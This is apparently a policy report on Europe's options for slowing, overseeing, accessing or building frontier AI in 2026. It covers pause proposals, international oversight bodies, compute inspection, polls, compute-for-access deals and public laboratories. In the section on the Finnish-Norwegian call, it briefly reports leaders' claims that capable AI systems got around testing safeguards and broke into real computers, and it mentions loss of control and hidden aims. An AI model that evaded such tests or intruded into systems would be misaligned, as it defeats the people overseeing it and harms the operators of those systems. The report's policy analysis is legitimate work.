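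The advisers also want companies to report near misses and learn from them, which goes further than the Code of Practice. They ask Europe to build up its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and they advise against compromising existing legislation. They wrote this four months after the AI Omnibus became law. Their advice does not bind the Commission, but officials who want stricter testing can cite it when companies complain.

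### What Pause IA wants

Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants governments to agree by treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until scientists know how to control them and citizens have had a democratic say. Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs, and governments would track who buys AI chips. One of its criteria for a powerful model was training with more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Applied in late 2026, that threshold would stop nearly every new model from a leading developer, probably including Mistral's largest.

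PauseAI's members protested outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September, according to *IA avancée* (Levy, 2026). Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates the Belgian branch, cited an estimate he attributed to Anthropic that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. The movement argues that nobody would board an aircraft with such odds, and that the companies admit they do not know how to lower them. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of large American laboratories had also called for international coordination and slower work on the most advanced systems.

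People often use "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably, but the measures differ in what they stop and in how easily anyone could check them.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What outsiders have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All training above a set limit | Use of existing models and work on small ones | Every large data centre |
| Conditional pause | Work on a model that crosses a stated threshold, until it has adequate safeguards | All other development | Test results, including those for unreleased models |
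| Slower release schedule | Frequent launches | Training and internal use | Launch dates |

A pause is the hardest of these proposals to end, though it is the simplest to explain. No test can prove a model safe, so a pause "until it is safe" could last indefinitely. Pause IA's supporters may accept this because they think developers should have to make the case for restarting, but most governments would not. If the pause instead has a fixed length, such as a year, and companies spend it buying chips and improving their methods, the first model afterwards may be about as capable as it would have been anyway, and people will not have had intermediate models to learn from.

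A conditional pause avoids stopping harmless work, and companies know in advance what they must do to continue. It depends on good tests and honest reporting, especially when a company is the first to know that it has crossed the threshold.

A slower release schedule is easy to verify but does the least to prevent loss of control. Suppose a company trains a better model every two months but releases one only every six. Its staff would use a model up to two generations ahead of the public's, and each release would advance three generations instead of one. Banks and hospitals would have more time to fix their software before criminals got the next model. But the schedule would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

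Amodei's version of pacing differs in that laboratories would keep improving their models, but more slowly. This requires a way to measure the rate of improvement. Laboratories could, for example, limit the growth of training compute. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, the largest training run after three years would use 8 times as much compute as today's, rather than 64 times. But better methods get more out of the same compute, so models would still improve faster than the limit suggests. Von der Leyen's wording was easy to support because it covers almost all of these measures, but that breadth will make it hard to turn into a rule.

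### The call by Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission had joined (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They included Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, but not the United States.

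The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers. They ask for mandatory safety testing and shared incident reports, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

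The third task would fill a gap, since governments have no agreed procedure for responding to an alarming test result. A meeting within days would be better than 20 separate reactions, but it would not stop a dangerous model. The nuclear agency has the same limitation. When its inspectors find a violation, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A similar arrangement for AI would be weakest against those two countries, which are home to most frontier developers.

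### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a smaller body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposal with colleagues from the G7 and the G20 in September. Solomon said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

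The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, including the United States and China, as well as EU institutions. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on standards, review one another's progress and publish a yearly list of the banks whose collapse would endanger the whole financial system. National regulators then make those banks hold extra capital.

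An AI version of the financial board might publish a list of models that need special safeguards and leave enforcement to each country. The founders could set it up in months because parliaments would not have to ratify a treaty. But the financial board works because every member already has a regulator with power over its own banks, and few countries have anything comparable for frontier AI. If the AI board reported that a new model was dangerous, the European Commission could restrict its sale in the EU, but many other members could only ask the company to reconsider.

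| | Institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call | Technology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | 21 countries and the European Commission | Canada, in talks with the G7 and G20 |
| Likely members | UN member states | A smaller group of governments, still to be agreed |
| Tasks | Standards, verification, emergency meetings | Evaluating models before release |
| Binding powers | None agreed | None agreed, and its model has none |
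| Means of checking | "Verification", by methods still to be chosen | Tests of the models themselves |

On 3 December, Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that the world needed a global tech stability board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In September he had been more reserved and avoided saying whether Canada was leading the effort.

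The Paris Call offers a modest start for either body, because its signatories also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). A permanent secretariat could collect those warnings even before governments agreed on anything binding.

### Could inspectors detect a forbidden training run?

A body that only tests models needs access to them and enough skilled staff. Enforcing a pause is a different job, since the inspectors have to find training that a company or a state wants to hide. The size of the largest runs helps them. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and someone tries to complete one in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

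10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips

The site would draw about 385 megawatts, at 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. That is over 40% of the output of one of France's smaller nuclear reactors. Satellites can detect the buildings and cooling equipment of such a site, and its electricity company certainly knows about it.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level in PauseAI's proposal, would need only about 3,200 chips and less than 4 megawatts. A government could hide that in an ordinary industrial building. An international inspectorate could therefore enforce a limit on giant training runs fairly well, but to enforce a much lower limit, it would need to know where most of the world's AI chips are.

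Inspectors would have to go inside even a giant site, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a new model, and only the computers' logs show the difference. A country could also divide a training run among several smaller sites, though training would be somewhat slower. Governments would have to give inspectors access to some of their most valuable commercial and military computers, and the United States and China have so far shown no sign of accepting this.

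### Washington, the midterms and Dublin

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. American officials and some technology executives argue that slowing down would give China an advantage. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds China and lets inspectors verify compliance. Trump's refusal covered that kind of agreement as well.

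The EU has again sought global rules on AI since the American elections of November 2026. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, although she expected this to take time. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing the rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

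The election changed less than European officials might hope. The president still negotiates for the United States and can veto ordinary laws, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States takes over the presidency of the G7 from France in January 2027, so Trump's government will set the agenda in one of the three forums Virkkunen named. Congress can hold hearings, control the budget and press for testing rules at home. Such rules would probably slow frontier development more than a declaration by 21 countries without frontier laboratories of their own.

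European leaders also have conflicting aims. In November they met in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. They discussed how Europe could build an AI industry and still develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). The two guests represent these aims, which compete for the same money and political attention. A government that is paying for Mistral's next data centre will find it awkward to propose a treaty that might leave the centre unused.

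### Can Europe slow the frontier alone?

Europe has few frontier developers, so it has little frontier development to slow on its own territory. If the EU stopped Mistral from training large models, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would continue at the same speed. Europe would lose its best-known developer and some of the expertise it needs to judge foreign models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth but does not need to win the race in scale. The signatories of the Paris Call accept in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

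This argument is convincing for rules on European developers, but less so for rules on anyone who wants to sell to Europeans. Suppose an American company earns €50 billion a year, €10 billion of it from the EU, and the EU makes slower development a condition of access to its market. The company can comply everywhere or leave Europe and lose the €10 billion. Complying is cheaper only if it costs the company less than a quarter of its €40 billion in sales elsewhere. If its main competitors also want to sell in Europe, they must slow down too, and the company would lose few customers by complying. But if one strong competitor gives up the European market, complying can quickly become the more expensive choice.

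Companies have already kept products out of Europe for a time. Apple launched its AI features in the EU months later than in the United States, and Meta withheld some models that handle images. Both blamed European rules. Market access still gives the EU good leverage over testing and paperwork, because these cost a company little compared with its European sales. A general slowdown would cost far more, and the EU would be asking for it while much of its economy relies on American cloud services.

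Europe also has leverage through chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, including those for training frontier models. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship these machines to China, which shows that export restrictions can work against a particular country.

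An embargo on new ASML machines would be a clumsy way to slow AI in general. Existing machines in factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep producing chips, so the embargo would take years to have much effect. It would also reduce the supply of chips for phones and cars. The decision belongs to the Netherlands, since EU law leaves export licences to national governments, but the US government has influence because ASML makes its machines' light source in California. The Netherlands might make better use of ASML's position by supporting monitoring. It signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and could require buyers of new machines to record who receives their AI chips. International inspectors would then know roughly where large training runs could take place.

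Alliances would strengthen both levers. Von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners in testing, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips for frontier AI, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory they need, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. Together with the EU, these countries could delay any laboratory in the world without the consent of the United States or China. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the American military for defence and are unlikely to risk that protection to slow American companies. Without Washington's agreement, most of them can do little more than take part in joint testing and share incident reports.

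Europe has one reason to want a slowdown more than the United States does. Von der Leyen argued that Europe can draw great value from frontier technology without developing it. If she is right, European companies would lose relatively little from a slower frontier, because most still have a great deal to gain from existing models.

### What the French tell pollsters

French voters seem more cautious about AI than their governments have been. In an OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, published in May 2026, only 8% wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what AI should prioritise, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% chose "performance and innovation". Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements banning AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

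CeSIA's article does not give the sample size or the full questions. Sampling error can hardly explain the 8% support for acceleration, since even with 500 respondents that figure would be accurate to within about 2.5 points. The wording matters more. The 42% combines people who want a pause with people who want a sharp slowdown, which are different policies, and half of the respondents chose neither that nor acceleration. The result therefore shows that few people want to speed up, but not that a majority wants to stop. CeSIA commissioned the survey and campaigns for stricter rules, so readers have good reason to ask for the complete questionnaire.

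A larger online survey covered 2,094 French adults between 13 and 15 September 2026, as part of a study of six countries. Levy, who does not name the polling company, reports these results for France:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend development of the most advanced models, or continue in order to benefit from them? | 48.3% suspend, 33.4% continue |
| Accept that France falls behind for the sake of safer AI? | 42.6% accept, 40.2% refuse |
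| How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 62.3% at least moderate, including 12.2% almost certain |
| Are the warnings from inside the laboratories sincere? | 49.2% sincere, 25.4% a marketing ploy |

For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on each figure is about 2 points. The lead for suspension is solid, though support falls just short of a majority. The lead for accepting that France falls behind is only 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from a tie. Support for caution drops when the question mentions a disadvantage to France, and any real law would bring one.

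Suspension had support across party lines. Among voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 55.8% were in favour, compared with 50.6% for President Macron's coalition and 48.4% for the far-right Rassemblement national. Men and women differed more on competitiveness: 50.3% of men refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31% of women.

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, sees these results as a familiar technology panic and expects fear to fade as people gain experience with AI. The youngest adults do not fit that explanation well. Only 4.8% of people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet 55.3% of that age group want a suspension, more than in any other. If about a tenth of the sample was that young, the 55.3% figure could be off by 7 points either way.

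The survey's timing probably also affected the results. It began the day after Amodei published his essay and less than a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the dangers of AI were widely covered in the news. The French AI Commission had cited an earlier survey in which 68% wanted a pause, but the two surveys may have asked different questions, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that support has fallen.

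Polls like these are good evidence that a French government could support a slowdown without defying public opinion. They offer little evidence that it would lose votes by refusing, because people who favour a pause may still base their vote on other issues, such as pensions or immigration. Respondents' rating of the extinction risk as "moderate" shows how worried they are, but doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

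## Securing access to frontier AI or building it in Europe

Europe can benefit from frontier models built elsewhere only as long as foreign companies and governments let it use them. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all its customers. Nič (2026) observes in *Evropa a špičková AI* that the measure was not aimed at Europe, but European companies and public bodies lost a tool they needed to prepare for the most sophisticated cyberattacks. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal site Lawfare.

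Europeans had had a warning in April, when Anthropic first gave Mythos, which had unprecedented hacking abilities, to selected American partners so that they could build defences against it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months to obtain a promise of access to the programme, called Glasswing. A contract with Anthropic might have prevented that problem, but it would probably not have prevented the one in June, when a government decided who came first.

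### The French council's answer

*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, summarises a note that France's state advisory council on AI published three days after the cut-off. The council wrote that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and that the restrictions were a step towards making such cut-offs normal. It thought AI might be changing from a mass-market product into a scarce resource that a few companies and governments control.

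The council wanted Europe to respond at every level of the industry. Governments would support both suppliers and customers so that European companies had a market to grow in. Europe would acquire enough computing power to develop its own alternatives, and would not let American companies take all of it. It would also take the opportunity to attract engineers from abroad. France and Europe would build up their own frontier research.

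The note also claims that talk of "existential risk" serves to justify locking down the most advanced models, which limits competition. But a warning about a product may be true even if the company that makes it profits from the warning. A model that can break into a hospital's network, for example, is dangerous no matter who gains from keeping it closed.

The council's defense of open models is more convincing, because nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a French hospital has already downloaded. But a downloaded model becomes outdated, and its developer decides whether to publish the next one. Nič reports that China is considering restrictions on its models, so Europe can't count on a steady supply of free Chinese models.

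### A strategy for the end of the decade

A longer plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026), followed in mid-September. It recommends that Europe secure guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI before trying to build its own. Monika Schnitzer chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Daniel Privitera works at the KIRA Center, a small Berlin think tank. Their 14-member senior council includes the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and Yoshua Bengio.

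Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the French AI Commission, sits on the senior council, and Milo Rignell, who had proposed a more safety-minded plan for France, was one of the research leads. This does not mean that Aghion now shares Rignell's view of the risks, since Schnitzer and colleagues say that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole text. The project took no money or instructions from companies, governments or EU institutions. A few people from industry commented on drafts but had no vote or veto.

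The strategy is about transformative AI, which Schnitzer and colleagues define as AI that changes the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology. They wrote their recommendations for a world in which it arrives by 2030, and the argument rests on four assumptions that they themselves call contestable:

- Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
- Access to the best models will then be essential for prosperity and sovereignty.
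- Europe does not have reliable access to them.
- Europe will therefore depend on the decisions of foreign governments and companies.

The third assumption needed little defence after June. The second is more open to doubt. If models that anyone can download stay close behind the best ones, losing access to the best would only inconvenience most companies, though it would still be serious for cyber defence. A reader who thinks transformative AI is decades away can reject the first.

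Schnitzer and colleagues argue that once transformative AI arrives, it will be too late to start preparing, because data centres take years to build and institutions change even more slowly. Many of the recommendations, such as faster building permits, more technical experts in government and better protection against cyberattacks, would be useful in any case. This is less true of the most expensive ones, since a country that had reserved several gigawatts of electricity for data centres would regret it if demand for AI were lower than expected.

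The strategy has three pillars: access to frontier AI, economic strength, and safety. It leaves out military AI, the spread of AI through ordinary businesses, and who should share in the profits.

### From 5% of the world's AI computing power to 15%

The EU has just under 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% in the United States and 15% in China, according to figures that Nič collects. One site in Malaysia, due for completion this year, will have about a third as much capacity as the whole of Europe, including Britain and Norway. European model developers earn less than 2% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose annualised sales grew from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years.

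The strategy's target is 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports. Tripling Europe's share would take much more than tripling its capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity today, of which Europe has 5, and the total quadruples by 2030:

15% × 400 = 60 units, or 12 times Europe's present capacity

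If the world total instead grew tenfold, Europe would need 30 times as much as it has now.

The target covers where the computers are, not who controls them. The strategy's main proposal depends on inviting American companies to build in Europe, and they could own most of the new capacity. The French council wanted to avoid this outcome. Ownership may not matter to a hospital that wants a fast answer from a chatbot, but it matters a great deal to a government that fears a repeat of what happened in June.

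### What €800 billion would buy

Schnitzer and colleagues estimate that a serious attempt to catch up with the leading developers would cost about €800 billion in its first three years. That is about €267 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget. According to The Decoder, the four largest American investors (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) planned to spend a similar amount in 2025, nearly $320 billion in total.

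Computing power explains most of a sum this large. In late 2025, OpenAI said it had committed itself to about 30 gigawatts of data centres at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion. This comes to $47 billion per gigawatt, or roughly €40 billion, including the chips. At that price:

€800 billion ÷ €40 billion per gigawatt = 20 gigawatts

A real project would get less, since it would also have to pay for researchers, data and electricity. But to match a company with OpenAI's plans, it would need something on this scale. Twenty gigawatts is about a third of the capacity of all France's nuclear reactors, so Europe would have trouble finding the electricity within three years even if it found the money.

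Schnitzer and colleagues think a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option. According to the strategy, the market pays a hundred times more for American frontier models than for those of a European "fast follower". A project that spent €400 billion and finished a year behind the leaders might therefore earn little of it back. This is a good commercial argument, but it assumes customers can always buy the leading model. During the 19 days of the June cut-off, a model a year behind would have been worth far more than usual to anyone who had relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A cheaper European model could therefore be worth having as insurance even if it were a poor investment.

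### Computing capacity in exchange for access

As an alternative, the strategy proposes a trade called "compute for access". American and Chinese companies are short of places where they can build data centres quickly. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with very large grid connections. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the company would guarantee access to its models, including restricted programmes such as Glasswing, on the same terms as for customers in its home country.

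The data centre is supposed to make the promise enforceable. It would cost tens of billions of euros, stand in Europe and draw power from a European grid. If the company broke the contract, it would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips, which would go to other users.

Such a contract would work well against a decision like the one in April, when a company chose which customers to serve first. If a firm would gain €500 million by keeping a new model for its American customers for six months, but would lose cheap power worth €2 billion, it would serve the Europeans too. The contract would do less against a decision like the one in June, because ignoring an American export order is a crime under American law, and managers would not commit it to keep cheap electricity. They could only lobby Washington, though the contract would give them more reason to do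 so.

Europe therefore needs leverage over governments to protect itself against them. Schnitzer and colleagues want an alliance of willing member states to use the points in the AI supply chain that Europe controls, above all ASML's chip-making machines. Stopping sales of new machines would hold back AI development only slowly, but Europe would only need a threat that Washington takes seriously. ASML's engineers also maintain the machines already in use, and withdrawing that maintenance would affect chipmakers much sooner than halting deliveries. The danger is that the United States would respond by restricting chips or cloud services, on which Europe depends even more.

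CFG, a Brussels think tank, suggests that Europe could gain bargaining power cooperatively by developing tools for verifying AI agreements, such as hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs, and offering them to other countries as a trusted third party. The United States and China would then have a reason to keep Europe involved. This would help only once the two countries had an agreement to verify, and they don't have one yet.

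European governments could also weaken their position by competing with one another. If Spain demands guaranteed access and Portugal offers a site without conditions, an AI company will build in Portugal. Common minimum terms would prevent this, but the countries that most want the investment will be tempted to break them. Small countries with little land or spare electricity have nothing to trade for access, so they would need the agreements to cover the whole EU.

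### Safety in the strategy

The strategy lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control as threats that Europe shares with the rest of the world. Its safety pillar is meant to protect Europeans from shocks that advanced AI could cause and to give them public institutions that can cope. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that Europe currently faces all of the danger but has only a small share of the opportunity.

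Access to foreign models would help most in defending against cyberattacks. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a new model 90 days before everyone else, and a hospital group needs 60 days to find and fix the flaws the model reveals. If the group has access from the first day, it finishes 30 days before attackers get the model, but if negotiations delay its access until day 60, it is exposed for 30 days. Equal access to programmes like Glasswing would therefore be a safety measure as well as an economic one.

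Guaranteed access protects much less against biological attacks. A French laboratory can use a frontier model to look for vaccines, but European access does not stop someone elsewhere from misusing the same model. For loss of control, the value of access depends on what it includes. Officials with a customer account can see how the released model behaves, but to search for hidden aims they need access to its internal workings and to unreleased versions, which European negotiators would have to request separately.

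The access and safety pillars could also conflict. A government that has spent a year negotiating access to a model and has moved its hospitals onto it will be reluctant to see the AI Office withdraw it. A company might also argue that a withdrawal breaks the agreement. The contracts should therefore state that guaranteed access does not limit the EU's right to refuse a model.

On the other hand, hosting would give regulators on-site access that they lack today. If a Californian company ran its internal research model, which the AI Act may not cover, in a data centre near Lyon, the model would have a much stronger link to the EU, and officials could ask for electricity records and computer logs on the spot. The host country could make such inspections a condition of the permit. However, Europe would be supplying land and power to develop the systems it worries about.

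More technical experts in government would help with all these problems. They could write the contracts, judge whether companies were honouring them, and work out what a new model means for hospitals or power companies. Hiring them is probably the cheapest of the strategy's recommendations, though the AI Office's trouble recruiting suggests that money alone would not be enough.

### A CERN for AI

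The rival idea is a large public laboratory, which its supporters call a "CERN for AI". European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest machines alone. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association told The Decoder in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, that Europe needed something similar for AI.

CFG has developed the idea furthest. The aim is to invent trustworthy general-purpose AI rather than copy American models and add safeguards afterwards. CFG's plans combine in-house research teams with funding for outside groups that pursue riskier ideas, modelled on the American agency DARPA. Britain, Switzerland and other partners could join. CFG estimated the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing power.

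This is about 4% of the €800 billion that Schnitzer and colleagues estimate, partly because CFG made its calculation before the largest companies multiplied their spending, and partly because the two projects have different aims. A commercial challenger has to match the leaders' models and serve millions of customers, while a laboratory can test a new method on a smaller model. But some dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, so methods from a laboratory that never trained one might fail when others used them on a larger scale.

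In comments on plans for a European Frontier AI Initiative, CFG said it prefers a public-private non-profit organisation because companies have little incentive to try entirely new approaches, and commercial and geopolitical rivalry forces them to "release or perish". A laboratory without shareholders could hold back a model that its researchers did not understand. But CFG also approved of a plan to hand successful projects to private investors. The new owners would face the same pressure to release, so the laboratory's caution would protect the public only until the handover.

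### What the EU has launched

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen announced a programme of AI gigafactories, which she described as a partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes the gigafactories as part of a plan to raise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund to build them.

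A gigafactory is a data centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips that companies and scientists would use to train large models. The EU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026 and raised the number of sites to seven. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from national governments, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, and the chips will be American, as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out. The US government could therefore stop the programme before any model is trained by restricting chip exports.

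The seven sites together would draw about 840 megawatts, assuming 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. That is less than a twentieth of the 20 gigawatts that €800 billion might buy. Still, one gigafactory could train a model well above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would pass that threshold in about three days.

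A gigafactory rents out computers and has no research programme of its own, so the safety of the AI trained there depends on its customers. Bálint Pataki of CFG nevertheless told Science|Business in 2025 that gigafactories were the right way to build a CERN for AI, because researchers would have to explore several promising directions to invent trustworthy AI and would need a lot of computing power. He accepted that other EU programmes would lose funding as a result. His argument holds if someone reserves part of the computing power for that research, since commercial customers could otherwise outbid the safety researchers.

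RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to CERN in spirit but far smaller. It grew out of von der Leyen's promise of a European AI research council. The Commission built its plans for AI in science around a virtual institute, according to ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?*, so RAISE coordinates existing groups instead of gathering them on one site. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors can offer models, computing time, software, data or training, and must show a commitment beyond their direct commercial interests.

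CFG had wanted one part of RAISE to apply AI to medicine, materials and climate science, and the other to develop European general-purpose models that were "explicitly trustworthy". The pledges mainly suit the first part. They also leave scientists dependent on donors, since a biologist who builds her work around a free Google DeepMind model may have to start again if the company withdraws it.

In February 2026 the Commission also opened a competition to fund a single project that would train a European frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The newest initiative, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), comes closest to CFG's design. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). EFAI is a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing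 time with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). It should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

EFAI will use 100 million hours of chip time a year to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). A year has about 8,766 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running all year. At the speed assumed above, they would perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough to train the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier examples four times. That is enough for respectable research, but EFAI could not keep up with companies that have hundreds of thousands of chips.

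| Project | Form | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's CERN for AI | Public-private non-profit laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | Invent trustworthy general-purpose AI |
| Gigafactories | Up to seven computing centres | €30 billion hoped for, about €1 billion committed at the launch | Computing power for companies and scientists |
| RAISE | Virtual institute | Public research funds and donations in kind | AI for science |
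| EFAI | Non-profit laboratory | €800 million of private money over five years, plus public computing time | New kinds of AI |

EFAI has roughly the legal form CFG wanted, and the gigafactories would have roughly the budget it wanted if the private money arrives. So far the EU has not combined the two or made safety the main task of either.

### The industrial envoy's blueprint

On 30 November, von der Leyen presented recommendations by Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI and a former co-head of the software company SAP. *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that their main goal is 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. Schnitzer and colleagues had proposed the same figure eleven weeks earlier. Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18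 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

Planning and building a large data centre takes longer than the deadline allows, so the deadline makes sense only for decisions and contracts, or for getting companies to use AI. The Commission's priorities fit the last of these. It wants faster adoption in healthcare, manufacturing, agriculture and transport, according to *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (Vyggo, 2026).

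An industrial strategy would build on Europe's existing strengths. Siemens and BMW have decades of data on how machines behave and break, which OpenAI can't collect from the internet. A model that predicts when a turbine bearing will fail can be worth a lot of money without being near the frontier, and it poses little catastrophic risk. But many factories will also want general-purpose agents to plan production or write software. If these come from American companies, faster adoption will increase the damage the next cut-off of access could do.

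Two days after Snabe's report, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens presented joint projects at a summit in Paris. Mistral and ASML plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and others in the group will set up AI chip design centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency said the projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's output by 2030–2035. That would be a little under 1% of the EU economy. The estimate comes from a government promoting the projects, and it depends on companies carrying them out and finding customers.

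Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Emmanuel Macron said Europe wanted to win the race. Less than a month earlier, he had launched the Paris Call for AI safety, and in September von der Leyen had offered to help companies slow down. They may see no contradiction, since a country can want everyone to slow down and still not want to come last, but each new competitor makes a slowdown harder to negotiate.

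### Would a European developer make AI safer?

Supporters of European frontier AI argue that if Europe cannot build its own, it will have to accept whatever others decide is safe. The people who train a model know more about its weaknesses than outsiders who test it for a few weeks. A government with no developers at home may also have little influence when the United States and China discuss limits on AI. Pataki told Science|Business that the gigafactories might be Europe's only chance to raise money quickly enough for "the trustworthy AI of tomorrow".

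The strongest part of this case is that a European alternative would make EU rules easier to enforce. Suppose that withdrawing a dangerous American model would cost European companies €1 billion a week if they had no replacement, but perhaps only €200 million if they could switch to a somewhat weaker European one. The Commission would find it much easier to use its powers if the European model were available, and the American company would know it. The replacement would not need to be the best in the world. This fits the view of Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, who told DW that sovereignty means having substantial abilities of one's own in key technologies and a free choice of where to buy the rest.

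Opponents reply that every developer founded to make AI safer has ended up competing to build the most capable models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, partly out of concern that Google would dominate AI. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. Anthropic then became one of the leading developers, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise not to train a model without sufficient safeguards. A public laboratory would have no investors, but ministers who had spent billions on a "sovereign" model would want it released before the next election.

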